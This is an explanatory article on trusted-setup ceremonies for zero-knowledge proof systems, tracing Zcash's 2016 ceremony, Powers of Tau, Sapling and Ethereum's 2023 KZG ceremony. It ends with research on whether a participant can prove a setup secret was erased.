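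Todd offered no evidence that anyone had tampered with the disc, and his argument doesn't require any. The ceremony had six participants so that users would not have to trust any one of them. But if the image was bad, all six were compromised, whatever they did with their laptops afterwards.

### What a later audit could settle

Zcash's developers answered that anyone could examine the software after the event. They published the source code, the build script and hashes of the disc images, and they designed the build to be deterministic, so that the same source code and tools would always give the same result. An outsider could then rebuild the image and confirm that the disc contained what the published code produces. The participants also kept their discs for inspection. Sean Bowe, who wrote the ceremony software and coordinated the event, argued that a later review could catch any problem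 with it.

This would have worried an attacker, because anyone could discover a backdoor in the image, however much later they looked. But rebuilding the image is not enough, because two people who use the same malicious compiler will produce identical malicious discs. Someone also has to examine the compiler and the copy of Alpine. Todd accepted that such a review was possible, but complained that a year after the ceremony nobody had done it properly. Bowe agreed that more auditing was needed. When Todd gave his talk, the broken address was still blocking attempts to reproduce the build.

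The timing made matters worse, because the team finalised the images only on 21 October, the day before the ceremony, after an update to fix a newly disclosed flaw in Linux. The company also kept the code secret until the ceremony was over. Bryan Ford, a computer scientist whom Peck consulted, objected that only the secret numbers should need to be kept secret. Wilcox replied that secrecy was not the main defence. Keeping the code secret did give attackers less time to prepare, but it also meant that outside reviewers could find a backdoor only after the ceremony was over.

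NCC Group carried out the most thorough examination. Hinch ran his real compute node in a guarded facility in Austin and attacked a copy running beside it. He had administrator access to the copy and passwords that let him switch off some of its protections. CoinDesk's *Zcash Audit Finds No Serious Issues in Launch Ceremony Security* reports that only one attack partly succeeded. Hinch read 2.2 of the copy's 8 gigabytes of memory through a FireWire card he had installed beforehand, but the secrets were not in that part.

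NCC Group also booted the discs and watched what they did. Electric Coin Company's *Ceremony Audit Results* quotes NCC Group as finding no malicious processes and no attempts to send anything over a network, and as giving its expert opinion that the real compute node "was not compromised". This is good evidence that no outsider broke into that station, and a ceremony needs only one uncompromised station. But it doesn't answer Todd's objection, because software could generate predictable random numbers without starting a suspicious process or contacting anyone.

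After the ceremony, Bowe's team ran the verification program on the transcript, obtained the final parameters from it, and published everything needed to repeat the check. However, checking the transcript can't show whether the secrets were hard to guess.

Wilcox acknowledged several other weaknesses. He wrote that the air gap had replaced the network with the software and hardware that read the DVDs as a possible way in, and that he could only hope the new route was harder to exploit. He conceded that outsiders had no proof that the six had not colluded. He also thought counterfeiting might be possible in ways unrelated to the setup, and planned to campaign for a feature that would let anyone measure the total Zcash in circulation.

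In its statement before the ceremony, Electric Coin Company suggested a way to reduce shared weaknesses. Some participants could protect their secrets with Intel's secure hardware, others with ARM's, and others with neither, so that flaws in both products would still leave some secrets safe. The same reasoning applies to software. If two teams had written the ceremony program separately, and participants had run it on different operating systems with different compilers, a single bad disc image would not have been enough to compromise everyone.

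How independent the six participants were depends on the attack. Someone trying to bribe them or spy on their computers had to succeed six times, while someone who could tamper with the shared disc image had to succeed only once. A malicious message that exploited a bug in the DVD-reading software is an intermediate case. Every station would have had the same bug, but the attacker would have had to get the message to all six and would have left a copy on a write-once disc each time.

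Todd eventually put his account back online "as it's a fun story regardless". He explained that the original setup was "pretty much no longer relevant" because Zcash had replaced its original cryptography, which turned out to have a flaw unrelated to the ceremony. According to the Zcash Foundation's software documentation, a later upgrade also stopped people from adding money to the original shielded pool, the part of Zcash's supply that had relied on the 2016 parameters. The coins still in that pool now depend on parameters from a 2018 ceremony, in which people could take one turn and leave.

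## How did ceremonies open to anyone, and how does one contribute?

In November 2017, Sean Bowe, Ariel Gabizon and Ian Miers published a protocol that let people join a ceremony at any time, take one turn and leave. Bowe, who had coordinated Zcash's 2016 ceremony, writes in Electric Coin Company's *Improved zk-SNARK Multi-party Computation Protocol* that the new protocol can handle a practically unlimited number of participants. The protocol has two phases and produces parameters for Groth16 instead of Pinocchio.

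### Powers first, circuit second

In phase one, participants compute powers of tau using the update rule that Alice, Bob and Carol followed. This phase doesn't depend on what anyone wants to prove, so one ceremony can serve every circuit up to a certain size. For Groth16, each participant also updates two more lists in the same turn, one containing the powers of tau multiplied by a secret alpha and the other containing them multiplied by a secret beta.

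Phase two adapts the result to one circuit. Groth16 turns the circuit's equations into polynomials, and its reference string must contain values of these polynomials at tau, combined with one more secret, delta. A prover who doesn't know delta can only scale and combine the elements that contain it, so the proof has to follow the circuit's equations.

Suppose the circuit's polynomial is P(X) = X^2 + 3, and phase one ended with Carol's string of 247, 451 and 222, where tau is 12. Anyone can compute g^(P(tau)) by multiplying the second element, 451, by 64^3, which gives 340. This needs no secret, because P(tau) is a sum of hidden powers with public coefficients. Two new participants, Dave and Erin, then take turns. Dave picks 2 and raises 340 to that power, which gives 270. Erin picks 3 and turns 270 into 418. The hidden exponent is now delta × P(tau), with delta = 2 × 3 = 6. (Groth16 actually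 divides by delta, but the principle is the same.)

Wang and colleagues, citing the designers' figures, report that phase two runs four times faster than phase one and transfers about a third as much data. Projects can therefore share phase one and run only phase two themselves.

Each phase needs its own honest participant. If Dave and Erin colluded, they would know that delta is 6 and could forge proofs for this circuit, even if Alice, Bob and Carol were all honest. Some projects later launched without running phase two, which also made it possible to forge proofs.

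### The closing beacon

Bowe, Gabizon and Miers replaced the advance commitments of 2016 with a random beacon, a public source of random numbers that nobody can predict before a set time. After the last participant finishes a phase, the coordinator updates the string once more with a number from the beacon. Like the commitments, this keeps the last participant from steering the result. If Carol's choice makes tau 12 and the beacon then produces 4, tau becomes 48, which Carol could not have aimed for when she chose. Since participants don't have to commit in advance, they don't have to sign up before the start, and if someone drops out, the coordinator moves on to the next person.

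The beacon adds no secrecy, because everyone can see its number. If all the participants collude and know that tau was 12, they can multiply it by the published 4 to get the new tau. Nothing in the protocol helps in that case, so Wang and colleagues seem wrong to write that a secure beacon keeps a ceremony safe even if every participant is malicious. Bottinelli also seems wrong to present the beacon as the solution to a participant who discards all the earlier contributions, because it is the proofs of knowledge that stop that participant.

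Zcash's developers still had to find a suitable beacon. In *Randomness Beacon*, Bowe (2018) ruled out a hash of the transcript because the last participant could compute it in advance for every secret they were considering. He proposed taking a Bitcoin block that did not exist yet and hashing it about 2^40 times in a row. Each hash takes the previous one as input, so extra computers don't speed up the calculation.

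The delay is meant to keep Bitcoin miners, who make the blocks, from discarding one that would lead to a number they don't want. For the Sapling ceremony, which completed the new parameters for Zcash, Bottinelli reports a delay of 2^42 hashes. At ten million hashes a second, that would take about five days, whereas Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes. A miner would therefore have to publish or discard a block long before learning what number it led to. Even if a miner did gain some influence, Bowe estimated that the parameters would lose only about one bit of security for every bit of the beacon's output that an attacker influenced.

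Bowe also wanted the choice of block announced widely in advance. Otherwise an organiser could look at several possible beacons and pick the most convenient.

### A proof without the beacon

Bowe suspected that the beacon might be unnecessary. He wrote that even a totally insecure beacon might not matter, but that his team had not had time to write a proof. Kohlweiss and colleagues gave a proof in 2021 for a slightly simplified version of the protocol.

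The first step toward opening ceremonies to anyone was to drop the 2015 design's stricter requirement that the parameters look as if one honest person had drawn them at random. Kohlweiss and colleagues require only that the attacker can't forge proofs.

This requirement is expressed as a game in which the attacker can ask an honest participant to update any well-formed string, as often as they like, and discard the results they don't want. To close a phase, the attacker must present a string that passes the checks and has at least one honest update from that phase in its history. The attacker wins if they can then produce an accepted proof without knowing data that make the statement true.

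The paper shows that the idealised attacker described earlier would have to solve a variant of the discrete logarithm problem to win. This variant also gives the attacker an element with the unknown number in a denominator, which mirrors Groth16's division by delta. Kohlweiss and colleagues prove that this extra element makes the problem essentially no easier.

The result also covers ceremonies that used a beacon, because the proof can treat the beacon as one more dishonest participant. Even if a miner had chosen the Bitcoin block that Zcash used as its beacon, the parameters would still be safe as long as each phase had an honest contributor.

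### Powers of Tau and Sapling

The first large phase-one ceremony was named Powers of Tau after the list it produced. In *Powers of Tau Ceremony Proposal*, Bowe (2017) offered to schedule the volunteers himself, giving priority to reputable people but accepting almost anyone he had time for.

The Zcash Foundation hosted the ceremony. It ran from November 2017 to April 2018 and accepted 87 contributions, according to Electric Coin Company's *Completion of the Sapling MPC*. The closing announcement, *Conclusion of Powers of Tau* (2018), gives the size limit as 2^21 multiplication gates, so a circuit can multiply hidden values up to about two million times. The main list for circuits of this size has about four million powers.

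The company then ran phase two for Sapling, an upgrade to Zcash, from May to early August 2018. It reports over 90 contributions, and Wang and colleagues list 91. They put each participant's work at about 2.5 hours in Powers of Tau and 40 minutes in phase two. (Their text also gives 2.5 hours as the length of the whole Sapling ceremony, but this must be a slip.)

In the 2016 ceremony, all six stations ran the same disc. Electric Coin Company explains that participants took few precautions of their own because one person's failure could have ruined the ceremony for everyone. In Powers of Tau, a failed attempt wasted little more than the participant's own time. Bowe told participants they could use any software, hardware or operating system. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer, wrote his own version of the program in Go. A participant called Devrandom developed a more trustworthy way to build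 Bowe's Rust version. Many participants destroyed their computers afterwards.

Andrew Miller, one of the six participants from 2016, and Ryan Pierce took radioactive material up in a plane and used it to seed their random number generator. CoinDesk's *Latest Zcash Ceremony Used Chernobyl Waste* (2018) reports that the material was graphite from the Chernobyl reactor core. Radioactive atoms decay at unpredictable moments, so the timing of a detector's clicks is a good source of randomness. They presumably used a plane to keep the computer away from eavesdroppers.

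An ordinary computer's random number generator is unpredictable enough if it works properly. But if a popular generator turned out to have been flawed in 2018, the contribution Miller and Pierce made using the graphite might well be unaffected. Similarly, a backdoor in Bowe's program would not have affected a contribution made with Valsorda's, and phase one needed only one good contribution. The company's account doesn't mention a second implementation for phase two, which also needed a good contribution.

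### Strings that anyone can update

Once phase two begins, nobody can add to phase one without invalidating the phase two contributions already made. Suppose Frank distrusts Alice, Bob and Carol and multiplies tau by 3 after Dave and Erin have finished. Dave and Erin started from 340, which was correct for tau = 12 but is wrong for tau = 36, so they would have to contribute again.

Kohlweiss and colleagues recount that in 2018 Jens Groth, who designed Groth16, and four co-authors described a SNARK with an updatable reference string, to which anyone may add a contribution at any later time. The string is also universal, meaning it serves every circuit up to a given size. Anyone can derive the parameters for a particular circuit from it without a secret, so there is no second phase.

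Their security definition lets the attacker create the original string and make all the updates, except that at least one update, at any position, must be honest. The system is secure if the attacker still can't forge proofs for a final string that passes the checks. Kohlweiss and colleagues developed the game in the previous proof by extending this definition to more than one phase.

Mihir Bellare and two co-authors had already proved that a system can't be zero-knowledge if it stays sound even when an attacker makes every contribution. The usual argument for zero-knowledge relies on the fact that someone who knows tau can make convincing proofs without any private data. An attacker who made the whole string would know tau, and could do the same for false statements. One honest update is therefore about the weakest assumption under which a system of this kind can be both sound and zero-knowledge.

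Frank's contribution protects only the proofs that people check against the new string, so it wouldn't undo a payment that someone had already forged with the old secret.

### Why mixed terms are a problem

Updating is easy when the secret exponent of every element in the string is a single power of tau, or a product of powers of several secrets. To multiply tau by r, Frank raises g^(tau^2) to the power r^2. But the exponent of an element such as g^(tau^2 + tau) is a sum whose terms need different factors, r^2 and r, and raising the element to a power multiplies both terms by the same factor.

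Groth and his co-authors showed that any method of doing this, however clever, would reveal too much. In the toy group with tau = 12, g^(tau^2 + tau) is 316. Suppose a string contained this element but neither g^tau nor g^(tau^2), and Frank had a working method for updating the string.

1. Frank updates 316 with r = 2. The new hidden exponent is 4tau^2 + 2tau, and the new element is 252.
2. He squares the old element, 316, and gets 308, which hides 2tau^2 + 2tau.
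3. He divides 252 by 308 and gets 56. The tau terms have cancelled, so 56 hides 2tau^2.
4. He takes the square root of 56 within the group and gets 451, which is g^(tau^2).

Frank has separated the two terms without knowing tau. In general, anyone who can update a mixed element can take it apart.

Many SNARKs are sound only because provers don't have the separate terms. Groth and his co-authors showed that someone who has them for Pinocchio can produce an accepted proof of any statement. They believed the same approach would break most SNARKs of that family. A string with mixed terms can therefore be updatable only if the proof system stays sound when each term is public separately. Phase two of a Groth16 ceremony avoids the problem because participants leave tau unchanged and change only delta, which applies to the whole element.

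### Sonic, Marlin and PLONK

The 2018 design used only pure powers and products of powers, but its universal string grew with the square of the circuit's size. A circuit with a million multiplications would have needed more than 10^12 elements, or at least 48 terabytes at 48 bytes each. *Sonic* (2019) introduced a system whose string grows only in proportion to the circuit's size.

Marlin and PLONK, two systems from the same year, build on KZG commitments. They commit to the circuit's polynomials, as the prover in the toy example committed to X^2 + 3, instead of mixing them into the reference string. Anyone can compute these commitments from the powers of tau, so a new circuit needs no new ceremony. The proofs are longer than Groth16's, though the gap narrowed quickly. The sizes below follow from the element counts that Wang and colleagues give.

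| | Ceremony for each circuit? | Contents of a proof | Size on BLS12-381 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 (2016) | Yes | 3 group elements | 192 bytes |
| Sonic (2019) | No | 20 group elements, 16 numbers | 1,472 bytes |
| Marlin (2019) | No | 13 group elements, 8 numbers | 880 bytes |
| PLONK (2019) | No | 7 group elements, 7 numbers | 560 bytes |

Many projects have kept Groth16 for its efficiency and saved effort by sharing phase one. *Perpetual Powers of Tau*, a ceremony for this phase, began in 2019 and has no planned end. It supports circuits of up to 2^28 constraints, or about 268 million equations. Wang and colleagues count 80 contributions, each taking about a day and requiring a 97-gigabyte download.

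A project can take the string after any contribution and start its own phase two. Loopring, a currency exchange, did so after the 11th contribution, and Tornado Cash after the 30th. Contributions made after that point don't protect the project. If the first 30 contributors had all been dishonest, an honest 31st would not have protected Tornado Cash. Contributions also can't be carried over to a different curve, so Zcash can't use this ceremony, which uses a curve called BN254.

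### Making a contribution

A contributor to a ceremony like Powers of Tau follows the steps below. Ethereum's ceremony later reduced most of this work to a few minutes in a web browser.

1. **Get the latest string.** The coordinator sends the participant a file or tells them where to download it.
2. **Verify it.** The participant runs the structure and group tests described earlier before applying a secret to the string.
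3. **Draw randomness.** A cautious participant hashes the output of the operating system's generator together with something independent, such as dice rolls, so that an attacker would have to predict both. Bottinelli recommends paying close attention to any errors or warnings from the generator, which might mean that the computer has not gathered enough randomness.
4. **Update the string.** The program applies the update rule and makes the proof of knowledge. This can happen on a computer that has never been online. Some people run the program on several computers and choose one of the results at random, so that an attacker who has broken into one computer may have picked the wrong one.
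5. **Publish the result.** The participant sends back the new string with its proof and keeps a hash of the file for the last step.
6. **Erase the secret.** This is harder than it sounds. Bottinelli points out that when a program has finished with a variable, the value usually stays in memory. If the programmer adds an instruction to overwrite it, the compiler may remove the instruction because nothing uses the value again. Some languages have special tools that prevent this. Switching off the computer or destroying it provides further protection.
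7. **Confirm inclusion.** When the ceremony is over, the participant runs the verification program on the transcript and checks that their hash appears. For Sapling, Electric Coin Company published a list of the participants and their hashes.

### What a contributor still has to trust

Suppose Erin followed all these steps in both phases. Like Bob in the earlier example, she doesn't have to trust any other participant, because she contributed honestly to each phase herself. This holds even if an attacker gave her the string she updated, since the security game lets the attacker choose that string.

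Participants have to contribute to both phases to avoid relying on anyone else's honesty. Someone who contributed to Powers of Tau but skipped Sapling's phase two is relying on at least one of the roughly 90 phase-two participants having been honest.

Erin also has to trust her own computer. She knows she meant to be honest, but she can't directly observe whether the program drew an unpredictable number, kept it private and overwrote it. She depends on the people who wrote the program, the compiler and the operating system, and on the makers of the hardware. If she writes the program herself, as Valsorda did, she still depends on the others.

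Her check of the transcript also depends on software, and a malicious verifier could report that her contribution is there when it isn't. This risk is easier to deal with, because she can run a different verifier on another computer or ask a friend to. But she can't use a second computer to find out how the first one generated her secret, or whether it kept a copy.

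## What did 141,416 contributions to Ethereum's ceremony buy?

Ethereum's 2023 ceremony collected 141,416 contributions, about 1,600 times as many as Powers of Tau. The first several hundred were probably enough to keep tau secret. The others let many people trust the result without trusting anyone else, and made the string easier for the Ethereum community to accept because so many of its members had worked on it.

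### What the parameters are for

Ethereum needs its reference string for KZG commitments to data, not for SNARKs. The data comes from rollups, separate networks that process transactions cheaply and post the records to Ethereum so others can check them. Since March 2024, a change called EIP-4844 has let rollups post these records in blobs of 4,096 numbers each. Ethereum's computers delete a blob after about 18 days but keep a short commitment to it.

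In a later dispute, someone who saved the blob can present a record from it, with a KZG proof that the record matches the commitment. Suppose the blob is the polynomial X^2 + 3 from the toy example, and its value at 2 means that Alice owns 7 coins. Someone who knows tau could forge a proof that she owns 50, using the method worked out earlier.

Carl Beekhuizen and Trent Van Epps of the Ethereum Foundation said on the podcast Zero Knowledge in January 2023 that a leak would let an attacker lie about the data afterwards, and so forge the fraud proofs that some rollups use to settle disputes. Kobi Gurkan, who co-hosted the episode, added that users of other rollups might have their money stuck until people sorted the matter out among themselves.

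The attacker could not mint ether, Ethereum's currency, because the network's computers check ordinary balances, which are public, without using KZG proofs. But the attacker might be able to steal coins that a rollup holds for its users. Anyone who had saved the original blob could detect the false record, whereas a counterfeit in Zcash might never be detected. Still, the program that pays out the coins might accept the proof before anyone noticed.

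Ethereum has relied on the string more heavily since December 2025, when an upgrade introduced PeerDAS. Most computers on the network now download only some of each blob's pieces, called cells. zkSecurity's *Audit of PeerDAS KZG libraries* describes how validators, the computers that vote on new blocks, check each cell against the blob's commitment with a KZG proof. This makes a leak of tau more dangerous. In 2023, Beekhuizen said an attacker would still have to supply some data, because validators were going to download every blob in full. Now someone who knew tau could hand out invented cells that pass the check but don't fit together into any blob.

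PeerDAS also depends on the string having the right length. A blob's 4,096 numbers determine a polynomial of degree at most 4,095. The software calculates 8,192 values of it, and any 4,096 of them are enough to recover the rest. If someone could commit to a polynomial of higher degree, 4,096 values would no longer be enough. Nikolaenko and Ragsdale explain that a longer string would therefore be worse for this purpose, though better for SNARKs.

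By luck, the ceremony's output was sufficient for verifying proofs about cells. A cell contains 64 values, and a single proof covers all of them. The verifier's equation for one value contains tau − z, while the equation for a cell contains tau^64 − c, where c is a public number. The pairing on BLS12-381 takes its two inputs from different groups, so the verifier needs tau^64 hidden in the second group. The ceremony had produced only 65 elements in that group, for the powers 0 to 64, so tau^64 was the highest power available. Gurkan had asked why there were even that many, since EIP-4844 didn't need them. Beekhuizen answered that they added almost no overhead and that someone might find a use for them later.

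### 208 days

The ceremony ran from 13 January to 8 August 2023 and produced four strings, with 4,096, 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 elements. Each contributor used a separate secret for each string. The ceremony had no phase two, because KZG commitments don't involve a circuit. Wang and colleagues put the data at 7.21 megabytes per contributor, compared with 97 gigabytes for Perpetual Powers of Tau. The calculation took 12 to 15 seconds in a browser, according to Beekhuizen, and less than a second with some other programs.

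Participants had to sign in with an Ethereum address or an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The Ethereum Foundation's final record shows that 132,021 contributions (93.36%) came through Ethereum addresses and 9,395 through GitHub. At first, an address had to have sent three transactions before the ceremony began, so nobody could qualify by creating new addresses after it started. When the public phase reopened in April after a break, the organisers raised the requirement to 128 transactions, then lowered it in steps to 8. As the total passed 100,000 contributions, Blockworks reported that the falling requirement was one reason for the growth.

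The count therefore depended partly on how the organisers set this rule. It also isn't a count of people, because the foundation found that many contributions came from linked addresses under one owner's control.

People who had signed in waited in a "lobby" and were called in no fixed order. Each person's computer kept sending requests to the coordinator, and whoever's request arrived at the right moment got the next turn. A few days after the start, about 4,000 people were waiting. At one turn a minute, a newcomer could have expected to wait almost three days, though some got in within five minutes.

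SECBIT Labs had reviewed the ceremony's cryptographic code beforehand, and Sigma Prime had reviewed the coordinator and the website. Sigma Prime found 15 issues, including the critical bug described earlier. By the time of its January 2023 report, the developers had resolved all but one, which was of low severity.

The transcript is 242 megabytes, small enough to check on an ordinary laptop. If a contributor signed in with an Ethereum address, PSE Trusted Setup's verification page can also check the signature on the contribution, so others can match the entry to the owner of that address.

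### Satellites, explosives and a dog

From 1 to 16 April the organisers closed the ceremony to the public and gave longer slots to people with more elaborate plans. *KZG Ceremony Special Contributions* (Beekhuizen and Van Epps, 2023) lists 14 of these contributions and explains why each kind adds more assurance than another contribution through the website.

Some contributors made it harder for the secret to leak. The company Cryptosat computed its contribution on a satellite, which a thief would have trouble reaching. A team from the company DSRV Labs used a cheap miniature computer called a Raspberry Pi, kept it off the network and destroyed its memory card afterwards.

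Others protected against a faulty random number generator, as the Chernobyl graphite had in Powers of Tau. One team detonated four pounds of explosive and used a seismometer's recording of the tremor as a source of randomness, then destroyed the storage with a rifle. Another participant scattered biscuits on the floor and had a computer track the dog that ate them.

Large groups and detailed records made contributors harder to fake. About 40 people in New York spent a day making an album while four offline laptops picked up the sound through their microphones. A dishonest organiser could easily invent someone who clicks a button on a website, but would find it much harder to invent 40 people with reputations or get all of them to lie.

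Independently written software protected against bugs in any single program. DSRV Labs wrote its program entirely in JavaScript, and another participant wrote one for the iPhone, including the elliptic curve arithmetic. The other 12 special contributions all used the same program, *go kzg ceremony client*, so a bug in how it handled secrets might have affected all of them, whatever the source of their randomness.

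The organisers had encouraged separate programs from the start. In an early planning discussion, *Sharding multi-party computation ceremony*, a commenter warned that the ceremony would have a single point of failure if everyone ran the same client. The Ethereum Foundation published a specification instead of an official program, and its *KZG Summoning Ceremony Timeline* offers grants of up to $10,000 for full implementations. Wang and colleagues count ten implementations and call the ceremony a model example. Most people still seem to have used the website, because it was the easiest option.

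### What the numbers added

If each contributor independently has a 90% chance of failing at least one of the four conditions for honesty, perhaps because of malware or a bad random number, the chance that all n contributors fail is 0.9^n. A 90% failure rate is already very pessimistic. At 99%, the chance is 0.99^n.

| Contributors | Chance that all fail, at 90% each | Chance that all fail, at 99% each |
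|---|---|---|
| 6 (Zcash, 2016) | 53% | 94% |
| 87 (Powers of Tau) | 1 in 9,600 | 42% |
| 1,000 | less than 1 in 10^45 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 141,416 (Ethereum) | less than 1 in 10^6,000 | less than 1 in 10^600 |

The numbers in the last row aren't credible, because contributors don't fail independently. If there is a one in a thousand chance that a single bug exposed everyone's secret, the chance of total failure is at least one in a thousand, however many people take part. Even if each contributor otherwise has a 99% chance of failing, the chance that 688 of them all fail independently is already below one in a thousand. The other 140,728 make almost no difference unless some of them avoid the bug, and a contributor with unusual software is much more likely to avoid it than another visitor to the same website.

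The probabilities are made up, but the conclusion holds for a wide range of values. It also agrees with what people at the foundation thought. In *How do trusted setups work?*, Buterin considered a ceremony with hundreds of participants close enough to needing no trust. When there were about 7,300 contributions, Beekhuizen said the main worry was shifting from collusion to a bug shared by all the interfaces or a mistake in the cryptography.

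Sceptics benefit differently. Like Erin in the earlier example, people who suspect that everyone else is colluding can contribute and then rely only on themselves and their own equipment. The *Retrospective* by PSE, a research group that helped build the ceremony, makes the same point. This benefit does grow with the number of different people who contribute, but each contribution reassures mainly the person who made it.

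Even a sceptic who contributed through the website had to trust it. It mixed mouse movements, typed text and the browser's own random numbers, but a malicious version could have ignored all three. The Ethereum Foundation's launch announcement suggested that people who wanted to convince themselves should write their own program, including the curve arithmetic. Some had written a client in an afternoon.

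People who started using Ethereum after August 2023 could not contribute to the ceremony, and a later contribution would protect them only if the whole network switched to the string it produced.

Ethereum held a new ceremony partly for public legitimacy. Van Epps said he would have wanted one even if another blockchain had already produced a suitable string, because Ethereum's users might not have had a chance to take part in that blockchain's ceremony. Beekhuizen also liked starting from tau = 1, which left no questions about where the first numbers came from.

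More contributions probably keep adding legitimacy after they have stopped adding much to the chance of an honest participant, since 100,000 makes a better headline than 1,000. But Van Epps expected credibility to grow only slightly once there were thousands of participants. He had also seen signs that a few people were contributing repeatedly in case the organisers later gave away tokens. Nobody seems to have measured how much the final count affected public trust. Someone who knows about the duplicate addresses may find 14 well-documented contributions more convincing than the other 141,000.

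### What the coordinator could and couldn't do

Ethereum called its coordinator the sequencer to avoid exaggerating its power. Beekhuizen said it basically just decided who went next. That role still let it delay or exclude contributors. Wang and colleagues found that every ceremony they surveyed depended on a central coordinator, which could censor contributors or come under attack.

The lobby made exclusion harder to notice. Someone who had waited three days could not easily tell whether they had been excluded or were just unlucky, whereas people in a queue can complain when others overtake them. Gurkan recalled that an earlier Zcash ceremony used a mailing list, so anyone left out could protest publicly.

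There is no sign that the foundation excluded anyone for being honest. Sigma Prime's task included checking that the coordinator didn't censor people by accident. It found that login tokens were sent unencrypted, so an eavesdropper could have copied someone's token and contributed in their name, or used it to send so many requests that the coordinator rejected that person. The developers fixed this by encrypting the connection. During the ceremony, an automatic blacklist for accounts that sent too many requests also blocked some honest participants, and the organisers cleared it four times.

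The usual checks would have stopped a malicious coordinator from replacing the string with its own, and contributors could have used them to notice if it dropped their contributions after accepting them. To learn tau by excluding people, the coordinator would have had to keep out every honest participant and fill the ceremony with participants it controlled. Anyone who finds a special contributor's contribution in the transcript and believes that contributor was honest can rule this out.

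Van Epps also described how Beekhuizen could turn malicious at the end and give a false string to the teams that write Ethereum's software. This would work only if none of them checked it, so the organisers asked the public to verify the result.

The website was a more serious risk than the coordinator. A malicious page could have sent every visitor's secret to its author, and the transcript would have looked normal. Participants could avoid this by using another program or by loading the page from IPFS. That network identifies each file by its hash, so nobody can change a file without changing its address.

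### Ceremonies on a blockchain

In the design by Nikolaenko and colleagues, a smart contract (a program on a blockchain) replaces the coordinator. The contract publishes the current string, and anyone who pays the transaction fee can submit an update, which the contract then runs through the usual checks. Since no single company or person decides which transactions a blockchain accepts, nobody can easily keep a contributor out. The blockchain also preserves the transcript.

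The problem is cost, because Ethereum charges users for computation and storage in units called gas. Nikolaenko and Ragsdale reported that a contribution would take between 292,600 gas for 8 powers and 17,760,000 gas for 1,024 powers, or about $7 to $400 at 2022 prices. Ng and colleagues cite a lower figure from the academic paper, $315 for 1,024 powers. Most of the cost comes from checking the structure, which requires about two curve multiplications per element, at 6,000 gas per multiplication.

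By Nikolaenko and Ragsdale's formula, one update to even the shortest of Ethereum's four strings would have taken about 68 million gas, more than twice the block limit at the time. Van Epps estimated that running the ceremony on Ethereum would have used the network's full capacity for about four months. The contract also worked only with the curve BN254, and its developers advised using the code only for experiments.

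Lite-PoT, the 2025 design by Ng and colleagues, makes two main changes. The contract lets anyone challenge a bad string instead of checking the structure of every one. It also stores a hash of each string instead of the whole thing, because resolving a challenge takes only a few elements, however long the string is. Suppose Carol publishes 247, which is g^12, followed by g^50 instead of g^43. A challenger points to the second element. The contract uses a pairing to compare 12 × 12, which is 43 modulo 101, with 50. Because they differ, it goes back to Bob's string. Ng and colleagues say these changes allow strings of up to 2^15 powers, about 16 times as long as before and enough for EIP-4844.

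An operator could also collect many contributions away from the blockchain and submit only the last string to a smart contract, with one combined proof of three group elements. The contract could check that proof with three pairing operations. By one estimate, checking 140,000 separate proofs of knowledge would take more than 1.4 billion gas, or over 46 full blocks.

This brings back a middleman who might drop contributions, so the operator has to publish a list of the contributors' public keys, which must multiply together to give the key that the contract used. This check alone would be easy to cheat. Suppose an honest contributor's key is g^9 and the operator's is g^20. The operator could discard the honest contribution but list its key with an invented one, g^20 / g^9. The two multiply to g^20, so the list would pass the check. Lite-PoT prevents this by requiring a signature for each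 key. The operator can't sign for the invented key without knowing its exponent, 11, and can't calculate that without knowing the honest contributor's 9. Anyone an operator refuses to accept can go to another operator or become one.

An on-chain ceremony of either kind would have made Ethereum's lobby unnecessary, and the fees would have discouraged people from contributing hundreds of times. But contributors would still have generated and erased their secrets on their own computers, where no contract could check what they did.

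## Can a participant prove that the secret was deleted?

No participant in an ordinary ceremony can prove it, and two of the six participants in the 2016 ceremony admitted this at the time. In Electric Coin Company's account of the ceremony's design, Wilcox wrote that there was "no way that we can actually prove" that the six had done what they said. He explained that they could have staged the whole event for the cameras and secretly combined copies of their secrets. Todd called it "IMPOSSIBLE" to prove to a third party that the six had not colluded, and told readers who could not trust him to stop reading.

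### Why no test can tell

Suppose Bob from the toy ceremony writes his secret, 7, on a slip of paper before his turn. He follows every instruction, publishes his string with a valid proof, then wipes his laptop and burns it on camera. His messages and the video would have been the same if he had not written the number down.

A test's verdict depends only on the messages and the film, which are the same whether or not Bob has the slip. He therefore gets the same verdict either way, or the same probability of passing if the test involves chance. So a test that passes every honest participant also passes every participant who secretly kept a copy.

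Questioning Bob further doesn't help, because he can do everything with the slip that he could do without it. Although he can prove that he knows 7, as the ceremony requires, he can't prove that he doesn't know it, because anyone who knows a number can act as if they didn't. The same is true of any person, company or software agent.

It relies on three premises:

- The secret is ordinary data, which people can copy without altering the original. As Goyal and Raizes (2025), in *Proofs of No Intrusion*, put it, "a perfect copy leaves no evidence".
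- Bob has somewhere to keep a copy where the person checking can't look.
- Bob decides what his computer does with the secret.

Researchers have found circumstances in which each of these is false.

### Filling up the memory

A device can't keep a copy of a secret if its memory is completely filled with other data. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) uses this idea to clear malware from small devices such as wireless sensors. A verifier sends the device as many random bits as its memory can hold, and the device sends them back. If the device had kept a 32-byte secret, it would have no room for 256 of the random bits and would have to guess them, with a 1 in 2^256 chance of getting them all right.

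To save time, the device can return a short checksum instead of the whole memory. Perito and Tsudik use a checksum whose key is the last few bits the verifier sends. The device can't start the calculation until it has received everything, so it has to store everything. With an ordinary hash, the device could compute the result as the bits arrived, without storing them. On a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the random data took about 59 seconds and the fastest checksum took another 28 seconds.

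The method works only if the verifier knows exactly how much memory the device has, nobody has modified the hardware, and the device gets no outside help during the test. It also needs a small read-only memory to hold the test program. These assumptions are reasonable when the owner of a sensor wants to remove malware. In a ceremony, however, the owner is the suspect, and could add a memory card or write the secret down on paper.

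The secret's small size is another problem. Perito and Tsudik suggest a faster version that checks only 512 of 5,120 memory blocks, which would catch malware filling 1% of the memory more than 99% of the time. A setup secret fits into a single block, so the same check would miss it about nine times in ten. The test program also needs 200 to 274 bytes of working memory, enough for at least six secrets. Perito and Tsudik propose including this memory in the checksum, so the verifier has to work out what the memory should contain.

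Later protocols relax some of the assumptions. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) compared seven of these protocols on three small devices and found them feasible, though slow devices took several seconds. Some newer protocols measure how quickly the device replies, so that a distant accomplice can't help it in time. But in one of the paper's examples, such a protocol guarantees erasure of only 90% of an 8-kilobyte memory. The remaining 10%, about 800 bytes, could hold 25 copies of a setup secret.

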